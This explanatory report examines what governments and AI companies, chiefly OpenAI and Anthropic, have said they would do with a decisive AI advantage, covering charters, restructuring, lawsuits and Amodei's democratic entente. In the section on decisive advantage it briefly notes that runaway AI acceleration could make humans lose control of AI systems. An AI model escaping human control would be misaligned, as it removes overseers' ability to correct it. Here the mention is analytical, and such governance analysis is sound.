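# What governments and AI companies say they would do with a decisive AI advantage

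## What the statements are about and how to read them

Governments and AI companies have made many public statements about what they would do if they had far more capable AI than everyone else. Some have promised to share it with their allies or with all of humanity, while others have mainly promised their own side that it will stay ahead. These statements appear in company charters, national strategies, export rules, sales offers and essays by chief executives. Most of the people they concern had no part in writing them.

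An early example is what Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, said about AI on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was giving an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region for the start of the school year, which more than a million schoolchildren were due to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The translation is from the state-funded outlet RT, as quoted in Meyer's Fortune article *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Some outlets read the sentence as a plan for Russian conquest, but Meyer pointed out that Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the entire world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies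 today".

The wording is fairly consistent between reports. The Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017) gives the same claim and warning about monopoly in almost the same words. Its version of the promise, that Russia "would be ready to share", is a little softer and leaves more room for conditions. The Kremlin's English text of the opening remarks doesn't mention AI, though in it Putin tells the pupils that competition between countries is always fierce and that Russia needs new advances to keep its sovereignty.

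Putin used two kinds of language that recur in nearly every later statement. In *dominance language*, the speaker's goal is to stay ahead of others. In *sharing language*, the speaker promises others access to AI, part of its gains, or a say over it. The two are hard to reconcile, since a leader who gave away all its know-how would soon stop leading. Putin's nuclear comparison suggests he may have meant to share only some of the technology, as Russia does when it builds reactors for other countries and sells them fuel but keeps its warheads.

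### A decisive AI advantage

A *decisive AI advantage* is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could override the opposition of every rival. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The holder could be a state or a company. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

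The word "could" matters in the definition because a holder might have such a lead and never use it against anyone. That possibility makes promises about its use worth studying. The definition also doesn't specify how long the lead must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter version of Bostrom's term that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. A two-year lead might be enough to do irreversible things, so it seems better to leave duration open and ask each actor about it separately.

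A decisive advantage is relative to what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

The usual explanation for why AI would produce a lead of this kind, when other technologies mostly have not, is that AI can do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In its account, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of human researchers no longer limits progress. The developer with the best systems then builds better ones faster than anyone else can, so even a small gap grows. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons, such as missile defences or cyberattacks that would disable a rival's nuclear retaliation. It can then stop all other AI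 programmes by threat or by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper cites, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the acceleration were fast enough.

That "if" matters because a decisive lead may depend on how fast AI changes. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would give someone a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise. He imagined a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% after everyone abruptly revalues AI research capacity. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

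Those who expect rivals to stay close have several arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability on a numbered scale. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29, so being first is worth much less than being far ahead. Getting far ahead is hard because returns to larger training runs may diminish, which makes pushing forward more expensive than catching up. Rivals can also steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs (distillation), and a desperate government could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that these arguments are not conclusive, since AI-designed algorithms might overcome the diminishing returns and AI-assisted security might stop the theft. They add that a runaway acceleration would make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case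 no country or company would hold the advantage.

Nuclear weapons pose a separate obstacle. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Patell and Guest observe that this would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions, and they think it "not at all clear" that anyone could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even ones that a superintelligence designed. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

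Nobody can settle this yet, but the statements matter even if the sceptics are right, because governments act on what they fear. Patell and Guest argue that rivals who merely believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage might be tempted to attack first, which gives Washington a reason to say credibly what it would do with that advantage.

### How large the leads are in 2026

No one held a decisive AI advantage in 2026, as far as the public evidence goes. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary with who measures it and when. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* carried an estimate that Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, published on 5 October. He put the gap between top Chinese and American models at 3% on LiveBench, a test made up of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier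 in the year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's best score was 81.1, and the American company Anthropic's was 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

Less than two months later, in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might slip as far as nine months behind, up from three to six months in a September estimate by Mozilla. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware also cited a report by the research group Epoch AI that put a slightly older pair of models six to seven months apart. Part of the apparent widening is an artefact, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. But some of it is probably real, because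 American companies had released stronger models and made distillation harder, and the US government had tightened its rules on renting *compute*, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI, to Chinese developers.

So the lead was probably several months, and it was hard to tell whether it was growing or shrinking. If leads compound as AI takes over AI research, nine months might be ample. On the numbered-levels picture, it might be one or two of the fifteen steps that domination would require. Benchmark scores can't show which view is right, because they measure how good the models are, not how quickly a better model turns into power over other people.

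The figures also show that "everyone else" means different things to different actors. Several American companies have a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. On the November index, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese developer, so Anthropic's nearest rivals were other American companies. The US government could count the four companies' lead over Chinese developers as a national lead, but no one company could count it as its own because the other three were also its rivals.

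### Access, gains and control

A promise to "share AI" can mean at least three things.

*Access* is the ability to use the systems. A teacher in Nairobi who can ask the best available model questions has access. *Gains* are the wealth the systems produce. A fund that paid every adult on earth part of an AI company's profits would share gains, including with people who never use a computer. *Control* is the power to decide how the systems are built and used. Other countries would share control if, for example, the developer needed their vote before training its next model.

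An actor can share access and gains generously and still keep every decision for itself. The teacher's access lasts as long as the supplier keeps selling, and the people who receive money from the fund have no say over what earns it. Control is rarely shared because it is the only one of the three that limits what the holder of a decisive advantage may do.

Some arrangements fall in between. *Open weights* means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer cannot withdraw that access, and users can alter the model, but they have no say in what the developer builds next. *Sovereign AI* is AI capacity that a state can use under its own law and, to some degree, under its own control. That degree varies widely. For example, a ministry may own the building but depend on a foreign company for the chips, the model and the updates. Putin's "know-how"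 is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean teaching others to build their own systems, which would give them real control, or selling them finished ones, which would not.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every statement, whether it comes from a president or a sales department.

1. Who is to benefit? The answer may be everyone, or citizens, allies or paying customers, and it should include whether they get access, gains or control.
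2. Who decides how the holder uses its lead and what it shares?
3. What happens to rivals? The holder might leave them to compete, hold them back, defeat them, or offer them terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours an *entente*, his name for a coalition of democracies that gains a lead in AI and offers others benefits for joining.
4. How long does the holder mean to keep its lead?
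5. What follows if the holder breaks the promise? A court, a voter or a treaty partner might be able to do something about it. Some AI companies are *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and it is a fair question who could enforce that duty.

Putin was clear about who would benefit, naming the entire world. He did not say who would decide what to share, so presumably Moscow would. As for rivals, the Associated Press reported his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have "no other choice but to surrender". His dislike of monopoly suggests that he did not want any one country's lead to last, but he did not say when or how it would end. He also did not say what would happen if the promise were broken, and his audience of schoolchildren had little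 power to enforce it.

### Words, deeds and silences

A *stated intention* is what an actor has publicly said it would do with superior AI, whether or not it means it. A *revealed intention* is what the actor's rules, contracts and spending show it is willing to do. For example, the tightened American rules on renting compute show that the government will accept lost business to keep some of AI's inputs from Chinese developers, whatever officials say about AI's benefits for the world. Actions are usually better evidence than statements, but here they only show how an actor behaves while rivals can still push back, which may differ from how it would behave with a decisive advantage.

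Three terms from game theory and international relations help in judging how credible these statements are. *Cheap talk* is a statement with no penalty for making it or breaking it. A *costly signal* is an act or statement with drawbacks that would deter someone who did not mean it; Patell and Guest give the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis. Publishing the weights of one's best model might count as a costly signal of willingness to share access, though companies also do it to win users, which makes the signal harder to interpret. A *commitment problem* arises when a promise fails to persuade because the promiser will later have both the motive and the power to break it. A decisive AI advantage is close to the worst case, since by definition no rival could stop the holder from breaking its promises.

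Very few official documents directly discuss a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a nation racing to superintelligence "likely envisions some end state", perhaps one in which it could effectively take over the world, but lists what such an advantage would look like as an open research question. The explicit proposals come mostly from individuals. Aschenbrenner, for example, suggested that once an American victory was clear, the United States should offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. Official language is usually closer to Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, which makes the same point as Putin's first sentence but without the promise that accompanied it.

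Most statements therefore have to be read for what they imply. This means supposing that the lead did become decisive and asking what the text would then commit its author to. A goal of staying ahead permanently, with no point at which others may catch up, amounts to seeking a decisive advantage if the author believes that leads compound. If the author expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier industrial technologies did, the same words may describe little more than a policy for exports and market share. So the reading depends partly on what the author expected of the technology, and it is a guess where nobody wrote that down. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a ministry that wrote nothing about sharing control may have decided against it or may never have imagined having that much control.

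## OpenAI's promises to benefit all of humanity, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has written down what it would do if it had very powerful AI. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. In 2018 it published a Charter covering the benefits of such AI, the power that would come with it, and what OpenAI would do if someone else were close to building it first. Since then it has taken in outside investors, turned its business into a public benefit corporation and published two more statements of its principles. It still uses the phrase "benefits all of humanity", but it has dropped several of the commitments that gave the phrase a definite meaning.

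### The Charter of 2018

In the Charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but a company that had such systems first and could run many copies of them might be well on its way to a decisive advantage. OpenAI says it would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

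It then commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. This is close to a direct promise about a decisive advantage, because it covers any influence OpenAI obtains, however large. The promise doesn't specify what form the benefit must take, so OpenAI could keep it by sharing access or gains, such as cheap subscriptions, a cash dividend or free medicines, without giving anyone outside the company any control.

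In the same sentence OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". "Unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much. On a narrow reading, the promise forbids OpenAI to help a customer stage a coup but doesn't limit OpenAI's own size. On a broad reading, it would forbid OpenAI to hold a decisive advantage, since a company able to override everyone else would surely have too much power. The broad reading is hard to reconcile with another part of the Charter, where OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This is mild dominance language, because OpenAI wants to be at the front to influence what happens but doesn't claim that it must stay there.

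OpenAI also stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need "substantial resources", and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. A fiduciary is someone legally obliged to put another's interests first, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. The child, or an adult acting for the child, can enforce that duty in court. OpenAI did not name anyone who could do so for humanity.

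### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

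The Charter has no outside judge, so OpenAI itself must decide whether the other project shares the right values, takes safety seriously, is ahead, and has a better than 50% chance of success within two years. OpenAI also has the most to lose if the answer is yes. A company reluctant to stop competing could decide that its rival is careless, that AGI is three years away, or that it is still ahead itself. It could reach any of these judgements honestly, because the evidence on all of them is thin and people tend to think well of their own projects.

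The commitment also applies only when a project OpenAI trusts is ahead of it. If the leader were reckless, or if OpenAI itself were ahead, the Charter would leave OpenAI free to keep racing. If OpenAI won, the Charter would not oblige it to do anything for the companies or countries behind it beyond its general promise to benefit all of humanity.

By 2026 the situation the clause describes was no longer far-fetched. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a stated focus on safety, had a higher-scoring model than OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index in November. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had spent much of the year "playing catch-up" with Anthropic (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*). OpenAI has not announced that the condition is met, and it may sincerely believe that it isn't,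 since better sales and test scores don't amount to a 50% chance of AGI within two years. But OpenAI has no duty to publish its estimate of that chance, so outsiders can't check what it believes.

### From capped profit to ordinary shares

OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing, but a nonprofit can't sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the subsidiary could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they had put in. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

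Caps this high matter only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, which is roughly what one would expect of a company with a decisive AI advantage. The capped-profit structure was therefore a promise about who would get the gains in that case, and unlike the Charter's promises, it included specific numbers.

Investors disliked OpenAI's structure. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured so that investors could own shares without caps. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped that part in May 2025 and completed a revised deal on 28 October.

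Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, described the resulting structure in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received ordinary equity worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company's valuation reaches a certain milestone. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, the foundation's stake was about 26% and Microsoft's was about 27%.

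Whether the nonprofit did well out of this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that everyone's caps added up to $1 trillion. If the business turned out to be worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $312 billion. If the business were worth $10 trillion, the caps would have left the nonprofit $9 trillion and the stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. In general the stake is the better deal until the business is worth about 1.35 times the total of the caps, and the worse one after that. (This leaves out the extra equity at the milestone and any dilution from later funding.)

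Taylor presents the change as a gain, because the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He has a point, since a claim on huge profits is worth nothing if they never come, and the Foundation can start spending now. It plans to begin with $25 billion for health research and AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's effects. But if OpenAI won outright, most of the resulting wealth would now go to shareholders, whereas the old structure would have sent most of it to the nonprofit.

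### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI complained in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, kept negotiating until October, when both allowed the deal on conditions.

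The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, counts 20 concessions. In the campaign's view, the most important one requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove those directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product. Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, and OpenAI promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

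Gioino writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control", but that figure is the share of equity that others own. With 26% of the shares and the power to choose the whole board, the nonprofit still has control, at least on paper. The more serious doubt is whether it would ever use that power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, which might count against Weissman's point, but Altman had his job back within days, so the episode mostly supports it. Another concern is that the same people may fill most of the seats on both boards. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar worries among experts and advocates, and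 OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. That assessment seems about right on safety, where the states obtained a rule and a committee with a veto. The conditions do much less to limit how OpenAI could use a decisive advantage. The committee could block a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but no condition clearly lets anyone block an otherwise safe model that OpenAI was using to put every competitor out of business, unless the directors chose to treat concentrated power as a safety problem.

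### The mission in the tax filings

American nonprofits have to describe their mission each year in a public tax form. Gioino compared the nine forms OpenAI had filed, which cover 2016 to 2024.

| Years covered | OpenAI's description of its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to see its benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible"; to share plans and capabilities openly |
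| 2018–2019 | As before, without the promise to share openly |
| 2020 | Small changes of wording |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself, and deploy it responsibly |
| 2022–2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing more |

Gioino is right that the form for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety, but the headline count of six changes should be five, since there were six wordings. She also writes that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. By her own list, it first appeared in the form for 2022, though earlier forms referred to "safe" AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, argued that it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The attorneys general secured a condition on safety decisions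 that partly addresses his concern.

OpenAI replied that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The new sentence is nearly identical to the Charter's mission statement, so the idea was hardly new when OpenAI filed the form in 2025. For the question of who gains from a decisive advantage, the removal of "safely" may matter less than the removal of two other statements. Until the 2024 form, OpenAI had told the tax authorities every year that it wanted the benefits of AI spread as widely and evenly as possible, and that no need for profit constrained it. If OpenAI's shareholders became enormously rich and everyone else slightly better off, that would arguably satisfy the new sentence, because all of humanity would have benefited, but it would not meet the old aim of spreading the benefits evenly.

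### The principles and the plan of 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new account of how it meant to pursue its mission. Altman describes two possible futures. In one, "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and holds the power that comes with it. In the other, power is decentralised and held by people, which Altman wants to bring about by putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He doesn't include governments in either future. He also lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

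Under democratization, Altman goes further than the Charter did. Besides giving everyone access, he wants "key decisions about AI" to be made through democratic processes and "not just" by AI laboratories. Such language about sharing control is rare, but it is also very general here. Altman doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over or any body that would make it, and "not just" would allow the laboratories to keep making most decisions.

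Altman leaves out much of the Charter. He doesn't mention a fiduciary duty to humanity, conflicts of interest, or the promise to stop competing with a safer rival. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais pointed out the last omission. The closest replacement for that promise is a sentence in which Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This could mean a joint pause, which might make the world safer than one company's withdrawal would. But OpenAI would remain a competitor, whereas under the Charter it would have stopped competing.

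Altman also reserves the right to change course, and can foresee times when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment is his word for letting people use AI freely to pursue their own ends, so trading it away would presumably mean holding back models or restricting what users can do with them. There is a good case for this. If a model made it much easier to create a new pathogen, an example Altman himself gives, few people would want OpenAI to release it to everyone. But the trade will look most attractive when AI is at its most powerful, which is also when access would be worth most and when a company that kept the best systems to itself would gain the biggest advantage over everyone else. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but that doesn't give the public a say in the changes.

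Six weeks later, on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a longer plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). OpenAI also issued it as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", which is easy to confuse with Taylor's post of the previous October. The plan's three goals are for OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth while working to share the gains widely, and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

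The last of these is the most generous offer of access in any of OpenAI's statements, and it is more concrete than anything in the Charter. But it offers only access, so a person with an AGI from OpenAI would depend on OpenAI for the chips it runs on, the limits on its use and every later version. That person's power would also depend on what AI others were running. If OpenAI had a million automated researchers working on its next model while each household had one capable assistant, households would be much better off than today but probably no closer to matching OpenAI's power.

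OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, the pace of AI progress will depend mainly on AI systems that do AI research. People who believe in a decisive advantage start from the same premise when they argue that a small lead could help produce a larger one. Readers of most official statements have to guess whether the writer expected AI to develop this way, but OpenAI's leaders have said they do. Their safety argument for building the system anyway is that human researchers will need its help to make AI reliably do what people intend. They also write that a good future can't have a few institutions holding most of the capability, and that many people and countries should "hold power". They don't explain how OpenAI would avoid becoming such an institution if its automated researcher worked and nobody else had one.

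Altman and Pachocki's best answer is probably the international organisation they propose. It would coordinate the leading AI projects and let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A body that could do this would be a real limit on whoever held a lead, and neither the Charter nor *Our principles* contains anything so specific. For now, though, the proposal commits them to nothing. They say that such a body should "ultimately" exist, but they don't promise to obey it, to slow down before it exists, or to give anything up if others refuse to join. Their endorsement may still have some value, since a government that wanted to create the body could quote it back to them.

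### Whether the Charter still stands

OpenAI did not describe the principles as a replacement for the Charter, though press coverage in April treated them as one. Desmarais, for example, called them "a new mission statement" and compared the "2018 version" with the "2026 version" as if they were two editions of one text. Altman never mentions the Charter, and its page was still online on 16 August 2026, with no notice that it had been superseded. OpenAI introduces the Charter there as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and Altman introduces his five as "the principles that guide our work".

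In August the Charter was still a published commitment, including the promise to stop and assist, but OpenAI's second set of principles contained no such promise. The omission may be innocent, since a chief executive's short statement need not repeat everything in an older document, and leaving a clause out is not the same as withdrawing it. But the ambiguity suits OpenAI, which can cite the Charter when somebody questions its ideals and the newer text when somebody asks why it is still racing. Altman's promise to be open about changes to the company's operating principles would be easier to believe if he had told readers whether those changes affected the stop-and-assist promise.

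His general defence of changing course is reasonable for principles that were guesses. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. The worry looked misplaced afterwards, but it led the company to its present practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from each release. A company that could never revise its principles would still be acting on its guesses from 2018. But the promise to stand aside for a rival is meant to bind the company when it would rather not stand aside, so the promise does little if the company can drop it at that point.

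### Musk's lawsuit and who can enforce the mission

Elon Musk sued over the mission in 2024. He had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $44 million, fallen out with the other founders and started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. His suit in federal court in California, Musk v. Altman, named Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company as defendants. He alleged that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and he asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity", as quoted in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

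After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they decided only the question of timing. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether it had betrayed its mission.

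The wider case was still open in the autumn. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, says that Musk asked the judge the day after the verdict for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, so that he could appeal at once. As of October she had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. His antitrust and false-advertising claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything together. In a separate antitrust suit in Texas, two of Musk's companies are due to face OpenAI at trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Both sets of antitrust claims concern competition between companies, so a win for Musk on them would not resolve any question about OpenAI's duty to humanity.

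The case leaves very few people able to make OpenAI keep its promises. Musk got as far as a jury because he had been a donor and could afford years of litigation, and he was also a competitor who stood to gain from OpenAI's defeat. Ordinary people who use ChatGPT, or might one day live under what OpenAI builds, have no comparable way to challenge it. The attorneys general have authority over the charity and used it to real effect in 2025, but they answer only to the people of two American states. Bonta signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on behalf of "the People of the State of California", who are about half of one per cent of humanity.

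Turning the business into a public benefit corporation adds little here. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, that would cost $25 billion. If the company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold would fall to $2 million of shares, which many more people could meet. But only shareholders could sue, and those who thought OpenAI was too generous to humanity would have at least as much reason to do so as those who thought it wasn't generous enough.

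### What investors have been told

If OpenAI listed on the stock market, it would also produce a new statement of its mission in its S-1, the registration statement that companies must publish to sell shares to the American public. Investors who lose money can sue over material falsehoods in an S-1. The document would have to explain when directors may put the mission before returns, which OpenAI's public essays leave vague.

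No such document was public by early December 2026, as far as press reports show. On 8 June, Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft and had not decided on timing. The draft was still confidential in early October, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. By 1 December, the company was aiming for an IPO in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Altman and Pachocki's plan was published in June alongside the announcement of the filing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). They wrote that AI's benefits should go to everyone, but did not specify how much of their return future shareholders might have to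 give up for that.

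## Anthropic's case for a lead held by democracies

Anthropic wants an entente of democracies to hold the lead in AI, not authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Dario Amodei first described this plan in October 2024 and has returned to it in three essays since. Anthropic published its own paper on the subject in May 2026. OpenAI's promises are mostly about what one company would do for humanity, and its Charter discusses rivals much less than these texts do.

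### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that "powerful AI" could do, which he defines as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thinks they could cure most diseases and help poor countries grow very fast. He is less hopeful about peace, because AI can help both sides of a conflict and is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives, and his "current guess" at how to achieve that is the entente. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute.

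The coalition would first get ahead by securing its own supply of chips, building bigger AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use its AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. At the same time it would offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competing with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and "not fight a superior foe".

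Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition's advantage might be temporary at first, but he thinks democracies may be able to make it last. He gives no date or condition for ending it.

The plan combines language about dominance with language about sharing, and the two don't fit together perfectly. Earlier in the essay, Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little for the developing world, and that we owe every human being dignity and equality. Under the entente, however, countries receive AI's benefits in exchange for political support. If a poor country's government stayed neutral, its people would presumably still be owed a malaria vaccine, but the coalition would have a reason to withhold it.

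The offer to autocrats has a similar problem. Amodei expects that democracies would use their superior AI to "win the information war" and provide AI services that dictators could not block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Serbia's Milošević government. A ruler who stopped competing with the coalition might therefore avoid a war and then lose power to his own citizens. That may be a good outcome, but a ruler who foresaw it would have little reason to accept the offer, and the strategy's last step depends on such rulers accepting it.

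### Limits on those who hold the lead

In January 2026 Amodei published a darker companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre. If one state's military controlled this "country" and no other state had an equivalent, he writes, that state would outsmart the others at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice". He also worries that such a lead would reinforce itself and become a "runaway advantage", which is effectively a decisive AI advantage.

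Amodei most fears the CCP having such an advantage, but democracies that are competitive in AI come second on his list, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies, including his own. Tyrants have always needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse. AI would remove that obstacle for elected governments too. He therefore proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries".

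He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears having too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could then operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such systems. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

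These limits address how to stop the winners from becoming tyrants, which the entente essay mostly left open. But they mainly protect the winners' own citizens. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he wants the coalition to contain autocracies from the outside. The only limit that would protect people in those countries from the coalition is the proposed taboo on "certain types" of offensive uses of autonomous weapons, and he doesn't specify which types.

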